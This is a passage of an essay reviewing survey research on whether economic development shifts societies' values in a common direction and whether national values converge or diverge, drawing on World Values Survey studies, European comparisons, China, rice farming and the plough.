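In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) ran the best-known test of whether development goes with a regular shift in values. They used three waves of the World Values Survey, covering 65 societies with 75 percent of the world's population. They found the two axes of the cultural map by factor analysis, which here meant looking for questions whose answers rise and fall together from country to country. National pride was strongest in poor, traditional societies, alongside religion and obedience in children. Inglehart says he had expected it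 to be highest in a society like Sweden, which he thought had most to be proud of.

Inglehart and Baker found that economic development was associated with a shift away from absolute norms and towards more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory values. They also found that a society's religious or communist past had a lasting effect on its values.

Societies tend to shift from traditional to secular-rational values as workers move from farms to factories, and from survival to self-expression values as workers later move from factories to services. According to Inglehart, this is because factories and the bureaucracies around them standardise people, while knowledge work calls for imagination and judgement. Industrialisation on its own therefore does not push people towards personal freedom. Inglehart and Welzel note that it made mass democracy possible "along with fascism and communism".

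The common path therefore bends. An industrialising country and a postindustrial one can both be following it while moving at right angles to each other on the map, so a researcher who looked at only one axis would see no movement in one of them.

Values are strongly associated with wealth when countries are compared at a single time. On the map of nearly eighty countries in Inglehart's lecture, all the rich societies are in the upper right, where values are secular and favor self-expression. The United States is an outlier among them because its people value self-expression but are far more religious and patriotic than people in other rich countries. Sun and Ryder (2016) report in *The Chinese Experience of Rapid Modernization* that Geert Hofstede, who studied work-related values in more than 40 countries, found a correlation of 0.84 between individualism and income per person. A linear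 relationship with income would therefore account for about 70% of the variation in individualism between countries.

A snapshot like this cannot show that countries change as they get richer, since the rich ones might have been different all along. Inglehart and Welzel therefore fitted formulas to the first three waves, based on each society's development and cultural heritage, and then predicted the answers in the fourth, which survey teams had already collected. Most of the predictions were roughly right, even for societies that had not taken part before. Inglehart and Welzel say their forecasts were far more accurate than random ones, but that is an easy standard. Countries differ a great deal and change slowly, so for a country with earlier surveys, a forecast of no change would also beat random guessing.

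### How many countries moved

A more direct test is to count the countries where individualism rose and those where it fell. *Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) assembled 51 years of data from 78 countries and separated what people do from what they say they value. It measured practices using census data on household size, divorce and the proportion of people living alone. It measured values using survey questions on the importance of friends compared with family, on teaching children independence, and on self-expression as a national goal.

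Individualistic practices and values both increased in most countries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*, the overall rise since 1960 was about 12 percent. The number of countries with increases is more informative than that percentage, which depends on where the scale's zero is set. These counts are similar to those of Alexander and colleagues, who compared the earliest and latest surveys in fifty societies, on average 17 years apart.

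| Measure | Countries | Clear rise | Clear fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist practices (Santos and colleagues) | 41 | 34 | 4 |
| Individualist values (Santos and colleagues) | 53 | 39 | 5 |
| Acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce (Alexander and colleagues) | 50 | 37 | 5 |

The last two rows both rely on the World Values Survey, so they are not independent evidence. The first row uses other data, but it is less clearly about values, because people who can afford their own flat may live alone without valuing independence any more than their parents did. Records of how people live also go back much further than the values data, which start no earlier than 1981.

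Even so, a clear rise in about three-quarters of countries, on questions as different as raising children and abortion, is unlikely to be due to chance. Support for other emancipative values also rose in the eleven postindustrial societies between 1981 and 2008, by 0.10 for gender equality, 0.12 for giving people a say, and 0.18 for personal autonomy. Santos and colleagues found that socioeconomic development predicted the rise in individualism better than disease, disasters or climate did. White-collar work, education and household income mattered most.

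The evidence is weaker for secularisation. *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020), an analysis published on a personal blog, found that Western countries and Latin America had moved strongly towards both emancipative and secular values. Most other regions had moved somewhat towards emancipative values but back towards traditional ones, and the Islamic East had hardly moved on either. This is only one analysis, and it uses its own method to construct the axes. But several of the regions that turned more traditional were industrialising during those decades, and Inglehart's theory predicts that industrialising societies become more secular.

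Inglehart also points out that people in secular countries have few children, and by his account the world had more people with traditional religious beliefs than ever before. Humanity as a whole can therefore become more religious while the average country becomes less so. Anyone using this evidence to judge what capable agents come to want would have to decide whether to count countries or people.

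### Reversals and stalls

Inglehart and Welzel say the trend can reverse, because threats to survival should push people back towards survival values, which in turn favour authoritarian government. The collapse of communism tested this when prosperity fell sharply in the ex-communist countries. Santos and colleagues found a substantial fall in individualist values in five countries, including Armenia, Croatia and Ukraine. Inglehart and Welzel also saw little movement towards autonomy and choice in many post-Soviet societies.

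These setbacks support the scarcity hypothesis, since values went backwards where life became less secure. They fit the socialisation hypothesis less well, because all three countries became independent in 1991 and the data stop in 2011, too short a time for one generation to replace another. Adults seem to have changed their values in response to current conditions.

Parts of the pattern can also fail in countries that stayed rich. Trust in other people is part of self-expression values, but Sun and Ryder describe research in which Americans reported less of it over time, while the Japanese did not. The same research found that families shrank and divorce rose in both countries from the 1950s on, but that the Japanese held on to more collectivist values and came to see social obligation and harmony as more important. A single scale from collectivism to individualism would not capture this,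 because people can move towards one without giving up the other.

Religion can also slow the trend. Alexander and colleagues found that better life opportunities increase support for sexual freedoms only to the extent that they also make people less religious. If so, a society that grows rich but stays devout, as Saudi Arabia and Qatar have so far, would change little in its support for these freedoms.

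### China

China is the most important case because it is large and grew so fast. Income per person rose from $90 in 1960 to $9,771 in 2018 (Chen et al., 2021, *Is a silent revolution in the making in China*), so if wealth reliably shifted values, the shift should appear there. But Santos and colleagues found that individualist values fell in China, and they singled it out as the exception to the link between those values and development. Chen et al. report that researchers have not agreed on whether postmaterialist values followed the growth, partly because nearly all the studies used a single survey and so could not detect a trend.

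Studies that follow China over time measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. In *Chinese social value change and its relevant factors*, Gao, Wang and Tam (2024) used surveys from 1990 to 2012 and found that attitudes towards authority grew more favourable, contrary to the expected direction. Personal values moved as expected. Sun and Ryder found that between 2007 and 2012, Chinese respondents became less likely to endorse tradition and conformity and less likely to reject pleasure and power.

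*Rethinking Modernization and Value Change in China* (2025) compares generations, using the World Values Survey's Chinese samples from 2007, 2012 and 2018. It tests whether modernisation caused a moral crisis by wearing away shared norms or instead produced emancipative values. The generations formed after China's economic reforms began in 1978 held more diverse and more emancipative moral values than those formed before. They also had higher moral standards, which counts against the idea of a crisis, and standards rose over time in the general population as well. Inglehart's mechanism predicts the difference between generations, but eleven years of data cannot show whether the younger group will keep its views with age.

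Surveys on sex show a similar but sharper pattern. Jiangrui Liu and Hui Yang analysed seven waves of the Chinese General Social Survey from 2010 to 2021. They found that attitudes to premarital sex and homosexuality became more liberal, while attitudes to extramarital sex stayed largely conservative (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Study reveals evolving sexual attitudes in China*).

Welzel's final step has not followed in China. The China Story's *Chinese youth*, which draws on the Asian Barometer Survey and the World Values Survey, describes young Chinese as Westernised but far from embracing Western democracy, especially after the COVID-19 pandemic. Welzel and Inglehart say that guarantees of freedom become undeniable "at some point". Because they don't say when, the Chinese case can't refute their claim, but it doesn't support it either.

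Newer data should help. According to its *Survey 2026* outline, the European Values Study planned its sixth wave for 2026, alongside the eighth wave of the World Values Survey.

### One direction and several possible gaps

Together, the surveys support premise 1 reasonably well for individualist and emancipative values, and rather less well for secular ones. This support does not extend to premise 2, because societies can move in the same direction without getting closer. Generational replacement can itself open a gap. At the pace in the earlier example, a growing society pulls 13 points ahead of a stagnant one in twenty years. If the stagnant one starts to grow only after the other has finished changing, the gap takes about an adult lifetime to close.

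The averages don't show whether societies' values converged, changed in parallel or moved further apart. Acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce rose by 0.10 over an average of 17 years in Alexander and colleagues' fifty societies, and by 0.20 over 27 years in the eleven postindustrial ones. That is about 0.06 per decade across all fifty and 0.07 in the postindustrial societies. The figures cover different years, so the small difference may mean nothing, but they give no sign that the other societies were catching up.

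## Whether national values are growing closer or further apart

Premise 2 is that the common movement in values brings societies closer together. In the largest direct test, Jackson and Medvedev used all seven waves of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022, with 406,185 respondents in 76 countries, and concluded that national values have moved further apart. Researchers who looked at fewer countries or other questions have found convergence or no change, and most of these findings are compatible.

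### The largest test

Jackson and Medvedev included every country with at least two waves of data. From the 1,011 questions in the combined survey file, they kept the 40 that appeared in all seven waves and concerned values in a broad sense. These covered topics from cheating on taxes to confidence in churches. They tracked the spread of country averages and each country's "value distinctiveness", meaning its distance from the global median.

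Both the spread and distinctiveness rose. The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions, but the average increase was small, about 0.004 per wave on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.024 over the whole period. Distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per wave. The 40 questions are far from independent tests, because two underlying dimensions account for about 81 percent of the variation between countries.

Countries diverged much more on a few questions than on the average question. The spread in their answers grew by 141 percent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven most divergent questions. All seven correlate strongly with emancipative values. Across the full set, the more closely a question tracked those values, the more countries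 diverged on it (a correlation of 0.54). Jackson and Medvedev found no significant relationship of this kind for secular values. Countries therefore diverged most on emancipative values, the type for which the evidence of a common direction is strongest.

Australia and Pakistan show two ways this happened. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. On divorce, Australia's acceptance score rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistan's barely moved, from 0.10 to 0.15. Jackson and Medvedev describe the two countries' early answers as fairly similar, which is true of obedience but hardly of divorce, where the gap was already 0.35.

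On the seven most divergent questions, averages for Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved steadily towards emancipative values, while those for Asia and Africa stayed about level. This also qualifies premise 1. Acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce clearly rose in about three-quarters of the countries that Alexander and colleagues compared, but that share depends on which regions the countries are in.

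Values in poorer countries also changed, however. *Cultural Churn* uses up to 145 questions to create an index of how much answers in each of 71 countries changed from one wave to the next. Values changed more in countries that developed faster. Average scores were 0.084 in Rwanda and 0.075 in Egypt, against 0.014 in the United States and 0.004 in Canada. Countries that started out poorer also changed more, but that relationship was much weaker when the interval between the second and third waves was excluded. The index doesn't measure the direction of change. Together with the average levels for Asia and Africa, it suggests that values in many poorer countries changed a good deal without moving consistently towards Western ones.

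### Whether new countries produced the rise

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether the rise came from countries that joined the survey later. They separated each country's average distinctiveness from its change between surveys, and only the change within countries showed a significant trend. They then repeated the analysis on 54 countries with at least three waves of data, 32 with at least four, and 18 with at least five. Distinctiveness rose by about 0.003 per wave in every group.

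The strictest check compared the same 33 countries across decades. Distinctiveness was about 0.01 higher in both the 2000s and the 2010s than in the 1990s, with no significant difference between the two later decades. New countries entering the data cannot explain this rise, but it is only about one point on a hundred-point scale.

These checks support the direction of the trend better than they support the largest percentages. The 141 percent figure compares the countries in the first wave with a larger group of countries in the last. Part of that rise was also almost inevitable, because nearly all the countries rejected homosexuality at the start and so could not differ much.

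Most of the divergence came early. On the seven most divergent questions, the spread grew most clearly over the first five waves, then levelled off between the fifth (2005–2009) and the seventh. Jackson and Medvedev tried several curves, and a gradual slowdown fitted better than a sudden stop. The early timing is plausible, since *Cultural Churn* also finds that values changed fastest between the second and third waves, in the years after European communism collapsed.

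### Wealth and geography

Wealth still mattered a great deal. Jackson and Medvedev mapped countries' values on the two underlying dimensions, then measured the distance between every pair of countries. They tested whether countries with similar incomes, locations, religions, levels of inequality and political rights also had similar values. The table gives the three most important results for each wave. A larger number means that similarity on that characteristic was more strongly associated with similarity in values.

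| Wave | Countries | Income | Geography | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 37 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 54 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 52 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Income was the strongest predictor throughout, but geography became much more important. Its estimate rose from 0.13 to 0.35 after the third wave. This rise is more reliable than the comparison with the first wave, which included so few countries that its estimate for geography could not be distinguished from zero.

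Jackson and Medvedev conclude that neighbouring countries grew more alike while regions drifted apart. They may be right, but the table cannot establish that neighbours grew more alike, because geography would also become a better predictor if neighbours stayed as different as before while regions drifted apart.

Rich countries are more scattered on the map of values than poor ones are, so the strong relationship between income and values does not by itself show that poor countries will come to resemble rich ones as they catch up economically. In the toy model of heritage and wealth, this scatter arises when wealth pushes all societies in one direction and also magnifies the differences they started with. Income then predicts values well, even though equally rich societies move further apart as they get richer.

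Richer countries also had more distinctive values. Income per person was the only significant predictor of distinctiveness in a model that also included inequality, globalisation, political rights and distance from the equator. In that model, distinctiveness no longer rose over time, so growing wealth might account for the whole trend. Jackson and Medvedev call this possibility provocative and say that any causal relationship needs more research. They measured income in current dollars, without adjusting for inflation. Incomes measured this way rise almost everywhere over time, so the apparent effect of income could reflect anything else that changed over the same period.

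Within Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values. Jackson and Medvedev found no significant relationship between wealth and distinctiveness within Asia or within Africa, though they warn that these comparisons use fewer countries (48 for Europe and Asia, 36 for Europe and Africa).

### Hong Kong and Canada

The gap between Hong Kong and Canada in acceptance of homosexuality widened between 2000 and 2020, as both grew richer. Hong Kong may be following Canada some years behind, but a rough calculation suggests that it was also moving more slowly. Hong Kong's score in 2020 (0.44) was still below Canada's in 2000 (0.49), so we can't compare their pace over the same range of scores. The calculation instead assumes that both places are on the same S-shaped curve and takes its pace from Canada's two scores. On that assumption, Hong Kong was about 16 years behind Canada in 2000 and about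 24 years behind in 2020. If the lag had stayed constant, Hong Kong would have reached about 0.55. This estimate relies on an assumed curve and only two scores for each place.

Although Hong Kong and Canada moved apart on that question as both grew richer, they clearly converged on another in the same surveys. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 5. Jackson and Medvedev use these figures to argue that wealth can affect values differently in different regions.

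The pair is a useful illustration but weak evidence about the effect of wealth itself. Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, and Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that the handover may have affected people's values.

### The European Union and its neighbours

Europe has more countries to compare, and some of them joined the European Union, which promotes a particular set of values. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) tracked emancipative values in 46 European and former Soviet countries from 1990 to 2014, on a scale from 0 to 100. At the start of that period, the old division between communist and capitalist Europe poorly predicted an individual country's values. For example, Belarusians were more liberal than the French or the Italians, and Poles were less liberal than Turks.

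By the latest surveys, support for emancipative values had risen in every EU country except Finland and Greece. It had fallen in every member of the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led bloc that also includes Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Support rose by an average of 0.38 points a year across EU members, EU candidates and other countries in the passport-free Schengen area, while it fell by 0.28 in the Eurasian bloc. At those rates, the gap would widen by about 13 points in twenty years.

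Across all 46 countries, the average score rose from 42.7 to 48.1 and the standard deviation rose from 8.8 to 10.5. European countries therefore became more liberal on average while moving further apart. Akaliyski and Welzel compared the first and last surveys of the same countries, so new countries entering the data cannot explain the wider spread.

Evidence that EU members became more like one another is less clear. Akaliyski and Welzel build on earlier research which found that countries joining the EU moved significantly towards the values of its core members between 1992 and 2008. In Akaliyski and Welzel's own figures, though, new members gained 0.43 points a year and old members 0.35. That difference is well within the margin of error and, even if real, would close less than two points of the gap in twenty years. This looks more like parallel change than convergence. Candidate countries,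 however, did gain much faster than old members once Akaliyski and Welzel adjusted for religious background.

Among countries with similar levels of development and similar religious backgrounds, those that started ten points lower gained about 0.3 points a year more, which is a form of catching up. Some of this may be sampling error, and the spread between countries could grow even if the catching up is real.

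EU membership may not have caused much of the change. Its estimated effect nearly disappeared when Akaliyski and Welzel controlled for development and starting values. Even with these controls, emancipative values rose much less in Orthodox and Muslim countries than in Protestant ones. They argue that these values became a mark of Western identity, which leaders elsewhere then encouraged people to reject. Still, Albania, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Moldova and Montenegro all moved closer to Western Europe, despite their Orthodox or Muslim heritage.

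Hien, Akaliyski and Welzel (2021) extend the European evidence to 2020. They find that EU populations increasingly supported the values the EU officially promotes and differed markedly from populations in eastern non-member countries, especially on individual freedom and gender equality. Agreement within the EU remains limited. In *Convergence or divergence?*, Van Houwelingen, Akaliyski and colleagues describe basic political values as differing widely across Europe.

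### Why the studies disagree

Kaasa and Minkov found that whether 18 countries converged, diverged or stayed about as far apart depended on the question. They chose the countries to represent the world's cultures in a balanced way, and had about 28,000 respondents in the first period and 30,000 in the second. The countries converged on which qualities children should have, as parents put less weight on religion and obedience and more on independence and responsibility. They stayed about as far apart on what matters in life, although family, friends and leisure became more important to people and religion and work less so. They diverged on moral questions, including those about homosexuality, suicide, abortion and divorce, even as acceptance grew.

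On those moral questions, Kaasa and Minkov agree with Jackson and Medvedev. They appear to conflict over children, because Jackson and Medvedev found that countries grew further apart on obedience. But Kaasa and Minkov described a whole group of qualities, and countries can converge on the group while diverging on one quality in it. Kaasa and Minkov's comparison also starts in the mid-1990s, so it misses part of the period when Jackson and Medvedev found the fastest divergence.

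Whether values appear to converge depends as much on which countries are compared as on which questions are asked. A researcher who studied only EU members would see roughly parallel change, but one who added Russia and its allies would see a widening gap. The result can also depend on whether researchers compare countries or the groups within them. *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures* (Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel) compares 85 ethnolinguistic groups and concludes that development makes the cultures within African countries more uniform. Groups within a country can grow more alike while the country moves away from others.

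More recent data are mixed on whether the early divergence has continued. Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) includes 22 countries where Pew asked about the same behaviours in 2013 and 2025. Disapproval of divorce fell in half of them. Kenya changed the most. The share of adults there who called divorce morally wrong dropped from 59 to 30 percent, according to Deseret News (2026), while the American figure stayed at about 22 percent, so the gap between the two countries shrank from about 37 points to about 8. But Christian Today's *In many countries, people see others as morally good* reports that disapproval rose in India and fell only from 61 to 55 percent in Nigeria.

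Rich Western countries also differ from one another. In the 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 39 percent of Americans considered homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 5 percent of Germans and Swedes.

### Disagreement within countries

National averages don't show whether people within a country agree. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, used income per person as a measure of modernisation and calculated how much individuals' answers varied within each country in each survey wave. His largest analysis covered 339 national surveys and about 540,000 people. In richer countries, people's answers varied less on economic policy, gender equality, immigration and their own left-right position, but more on homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide.

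Rigoli's estimates imply that if one country is ten times as rich as another, the standard deviation of its people's answers on those four moral issues will be about 0.36 points larger on a ten-point scale, and that of their left–right placement will be about 0.32 points smaller. People in richer countries therefore tend to differ more on these moral issues and less in left–right placement, though both associations with wealth are modest.

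One explanation Rigoli tests, from Inglehart and Pippa Norris, is that disagreement is low when a society starts to change, because nearly everyone holds conservative views and there is pressure to conform. Disagreement grows as opinion splits, then shrinks once nearly everyone has become liberal. On abortion and divorce, most people in poor countries still hold conservative views, while rich countries are divided. Most people in rich countries already support gender equality, while poor countries are divided on it. The explanation fits opinion on these subjects but not on economics, immigration or left–right placement.

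Education is relevant to the convergence claim because it is one of the things that make people more capable. More educated people were more liberal on the four moral issues in both rich and poor countries, but the difference was about three times as large in rich countries, at 0.48 points for each level of education compared with 0.15 in poor ones. Even so, age, sex, education and income together explained only about 8 percent of the variation on these issues, and less on economics, gender equality and immigration.

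Rigoli's analysis has two main weaknesses. It does not separate differences between rich and poor countries from changes within a country as it grows richer, and it measures views on gender equality and immigration with one question each. *Social Modernization and the End of Ideology Debate*, an earlier analysis of over 70 nations, supports his result at least on left-right polarisation, which it reports is substantially greater in poorer and less democratic societies.

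Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend over time in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others. *Toward an integrated and globally equitable understanding of political polarization* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) also reports little conclusive support at a global scale for the popular belief that societies are more divided than ever.

People within a country may agree on values that differ from those of other countries. Jackson and Medvedev give the example of Swedes and Norwegians, who largely agree on emancipative values, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different ones.

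### Whether the gap will close

The gap between societies' values has levelled off since the late 2000s. It should now start to shrink if some societies are only changing later than others, as in the example of two societies on the same curve, but stay where it is if the differences are lasting. We cannot tell which is happening from data that end at the plateau.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain by delay alone. If a society were only late on a rising curve, its emancipative values should hold steady or rise slowly, but they fell in the Eurasian bloc, and more Pakistanis came to value obedience in children. Economic collapse could explain some of the early decline in the former Soviet countries, but Akaliyski and Welzel reply that the divergence occurred despite later economic growth. Hong Kong's slow progress is also weak evidence against a shared curve. Kenya's change on divorce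 looks much more like a late society catching up quickly, though the evidence is one question in two surveys. Different societies may well have different futures, and at least some of the present gap probably reflects more than a late start.

The next surveys can best test whether delay is the main cause by asking about homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the topics on which countries have diverged most. If it is, acceptance should now rise faster in the late societies than in the leading ones, and the differences between countries should start to shrink. Disagreement within the late societies should increase first, because opinion there has to split before a new majority can form. For Hong Kong, the same rough curve gives a score of about 0.57 in 2030 if it changes at Canada's earlier pace, and about 0.52 if it continues at its own.

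If the differences are lasting, the late societies should stay where they are, move away from the leaders, or level off well below them. Researchers would need to look at the late societies directly, because a shrinking spread between societies would not be enough to show that they were catching up. Leaders near the top of the scale have little room to rise, so even slow change elsewhere would narrow the gap for a while.

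The European Values Study has begun collecting data for its 2026 round, with the first country starting interviews in December 2025. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey also gained a 2023 survey of India in its final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The Indian survey is too recent for Jackson and Medvedev's analysis. Surveying the same 33 countries in a fourth decade would give the cleanest comparison, because any change in how far apart they are would have to come from changes in their values or in how people answer.

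## How history shapes where values go

If a late start doesn't explain the whole gap in values between societies, the rest probably comes from their histories. A process is path dependent when its end point depends on where it began or on what happened along the way. Values could be path dependent in several ways, and each would produce a different pattern in the surveys.

With a *constant offset*, two societies change together and stay as far apart as they started, which corresponds to c being zero in the earlier model of heritage and wealth. With a *growing difference*, they move further apart as both develop, which corresponds to c being positive. At a *fork*, a small event determines which of several lasting outcomes a society reaches, even if it was almost identical to its neighbours beforehand.

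A toy example shows how a small initial difference can lead two societies to opposite customs. Suppose each young person asks three randomly chosen elders about a custom and adopts the majority view. If a share p of the elders support the custom, the share among the young will be 3p² − 2p³. A society that starts with 52 percent support has over 99 percent after ten generations, while one that starts with 48 percent has under 1 percent. The two could have the same wealth and heritage throughout, and someone who surveyed them only at the end could not tell that they had started so close.

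Researchers can use repeated surveys to look for offsets and growing differences. Forks are much harder to find because few societies were nearly alike until an accident separated them.

### Religious and communist pasts

The best-known evidence for offsets is in Inglehart and Baker's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*. They found that societies with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past had distinct values, and that these differences endured despite modernisation. Talhelm quotes Inglehart's doubt that modernisation would "produce a homogenized world culture in the foreseeable future".

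Personal faith explains little of this. Inglehart and Baker found that members of different religions within one society differed much less than nations did. A Catholic in a historically Protestant country should therefore answer survey questions more like a Protestant neighbour than like a Catholic abroad. Inglehart and Baker concluded that a religious tradition shapes a national culture, which schools and mass media pass on to everyone, including people who never go to church.

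But their three survey waves cover less than twenty years, and an offset that fades over two centuries would look constant over so short a period. Using later surveys, Jackson and Medvedev found that countries moved further apart on homosexuality, divorce and obedience in children, which counts against a strictly constant offset on those questions.

Political systems show a similar pattern over a longer period. In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) sorted countries into culture zones and found that the zones accounted for about 70 percent of the variation between autocracy and democracy in any given year since 1960. Democracy advanced and retreated in waves over that time, but the order of the zones hardly changed, and Western countries were always the most democratic.

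That figure describes governments, not values, and it doesn't show that the distances between zones stayed the same. If every country moved halfway towards the world average, the zones would still account for 70 percent of the remaining variation.

People's values seem to play a part in whether their country becomes and stays democratic. Welzel identifies a group of countries in the 1970s and 1980s, including Argentina, Chile, Czechoslovakia and South Africa, whose governments were far more autocratic than their people's values would suggest. All of them later became democracies. Hungary, Poland and Romania adopted the democratic institutions that the European Union required, which made them more democratic than their people's values would suggest. Populists later weakened those institutions. Welzel admits that the causal mechanism cannot be identified from such data.

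Welzel also reports that emancipative values are rising in every culture zone, but from different starting points and at different paces. Politics may partly explain the different paces. Some governments present Western values as foreign to the nation's identity, and where they succeed, education and access to information do less to strengthen emancipative values. Welzel thinks such campaigns can slow the change but not stop it. If he is right, present-day governments work to maintain some of what looks like an inherited offset.

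### Water on a seed

Talhelm's evidence for growing differences begins with how people grew rice. In *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide*, Talhelm and English (2020) explain that paddy rice took about twice as many hours of work per hectare as wheat, so rice farmers had to exchange labour. They also shared irrigation channels, and in some villages everyone had to flood and drain their fields at the same time. Farmers near Shanghai kept records of who had done their share of the repairs and punished those who didn't turn up. Wheat farmers could often rely on rain, so they didn't need to coordinate water use with their neighbours.

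These habits seem to have outlasted the farming. In a survey of 11,662 people across China, those in rice provinces were more likely to report strong shared norms about how to behave, even after Talhelm and English controlled for income and urbanisation. The difference also appeared among ten neighbouring provinces along the border between the rice and wheat regions, where other differences should be smaller. Economic development predicted norms better than rice did, but richer provinces had tighter norms, the opposite of what we would expect if wealth freed people from convention.

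Talhelm then tested whether the influence of rice farming was weakening. He used Chinese census data to measure collectivism by how many people divorced, lived alone or lived in three-generation households. The correlation between a province's history of rice farming and its collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, while output per person in China rose from about $100 to about $10,000. Output per person grew by 11,755 percent in the rice provinces and 10,139 percent in the wheat provinces. If growth simply made people more individualistic, the rice provinces should have been catching up with the wheat provinces in individualism.

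The result fits his comparison of modernisation to water on a seed, in which wealth makes existing differences grow. In 1969 the historian Fernand Braudel similarly argued that poverty had confined medieval civilisations to "a very narrow range of possibilities". On this view, poor societies resemble one another because they lack the means to differ.

The Chinese result is suggestive but limited evidence. Squaring the correlations shows that rice accounted for about 3 percent of the variation between provinces in 1982 and 14 percent in 2020, so most of the variation has other causes. The correlation could also have risen because provinces became more alike in other respects, even if the gap between rice and wheat provinces didn't grow. With only about thirty provinces, some of the rise may be due to chance. Only the 2020 correlation was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish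 that the change from 1982 was significant.

Talhelm gives four mechanisms by which modernisation might widen differences:

- *Choice.* People with more resources can express preferences that poverty once suppressed. American English books used "obliged" about seven times as often as "choose" in the 1800s, and by 2000 the ratio had reversed.
- *Selective migration.* Cheaper travel lets people move to places that suit them. Americans whose politics differ from their community's are more likely to leave.
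- *Awareness.* Contact with other cultures can make people hold more tightly to their own, as the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued.
- *Politics.* Governments and parties can win support by stressing what divides groups, or by promoting a national tradition, as China's did with the Confucian themes of the 2008 Olympic opening ceremony.

Of these mechanisms, choice matters most for the convergence claim because it links growing differences to capability. Agents that can do more of what they want reveal more of what they want, so if they want different things, their behaviour will diverge even if their goals stay the same. Migration can widen the gap between regions without anyone changing their mind, while awareness and politics depend on people's attachment to groups.

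Talhelm doesn't expect the seed model to apply everywhere. Modernisation lowers birth rates and raises divorce rates fairly consistently, and by one estimate a language dies out every ten days. He expects modernisation to have uniform effects on behaviour that depends directly on money, such as living alone, but he expects differences to grow in attitudes and values, which people can hold whatever their income. Countries that interact a lot may also converge, with the smaller moving towards the larger. For example, about 4 percent of Japanese words come from English, while far less than 1 percent of English words come from Japanese.

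This boundary is hard to reconcile with some of his own evidence. The Chinese index consists of divorce and living arrangements, behaviours on which he expects modernisation to have the same effect everywhere. The growing correlation is therefore either unexpected on his account or a sign that he has put the boundary in the wrong place. The World Values Survey results, which concern attitudes, fit his account better.

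Comparing men and women within the same country provides another test. Talhelm cites economists who measured preferences such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks among 80,000 people in 76 countries. The differences between men and women were larger in richer countries, though one might have expected greater legal equality to narrow them. The correlation between income per person and the size of the difference was 0.67. Canada and Sweden had some of the widest gaps, while Pakistan and Ghana had some of the narrowest.

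The correlation is strong, but it comes from comparing countries, not from following them as they grew richer. Less consistent answers in poor countries could also make the differences there look smaller than they are. Even so, the correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth makes everyone's preferences more alike.

### The plough and the children of immigrants

Some gaps between societies' values may be far older than any survey. World Values Survey interviewers ask whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and around 2000 the share who agreed ranged from 3.6 percent in Iceland to 99.6 percent in Egypt. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, trace part of this variation to historical use of the plough.

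The idea that the plough shaped beliefs about gender roles comes from the economist Ester Boserup. Controlling a plough or the animal that pulls it takes strength, and ploughing is hard to combine with looking after small children. Hoes and digging sticks are easier in both respects. Men therefore did most of the field work in plough societies while women worked at home, and people came to see this arrangement as natural. The belief survived after most families had left farming.

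To test this, Alesina and colleagues combined records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed with modern data on women's work and attitudes. They controlled for current income and each group's historical climate, land, livestock and political development. Women's participation in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower in places where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in places where no one's had.

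Societies that already favoured men might have been more likely to adopt the plough, so the researchers also compared groups by the crops their ancestral land could support. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. Groups whose land suited the first three crops were more likely to have used the plough, and they tend to have less equal gender roles today. Estimates based on this difference in crops were larger, at 22 to 25 points, but they rely on the assumption that the type of cereal affected gender roles only through the plough.

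Comparing immigrants' children is more informative about values, because they grew up in the same country, under the same laws and in similar labour markets, but their parents came from different places. Alesina and colleagues found that among daughters of immigrants to the United States, descent from people who farmed with the plough lowered labour force participation by about 4 to 6 points. Among immigrants' children in Europe, it raised agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs by 7 to 9 points, compared with 19 points in the worldwide data. On both measures, the difference among immigrants' children was roughly 35 to 50 percent of the full difference. Alesina and colleagues suggest that parents pass on this part as beliefs, while laws, markets and institutions account for the rest.

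Those percentages are rough. People who emigrate differ from those who stay, and their children may grow up in neighbourhoods that recreate some of the home country's customs. The European estimate also falls by about half when the researchers don't control for income in the parents' country of origin.

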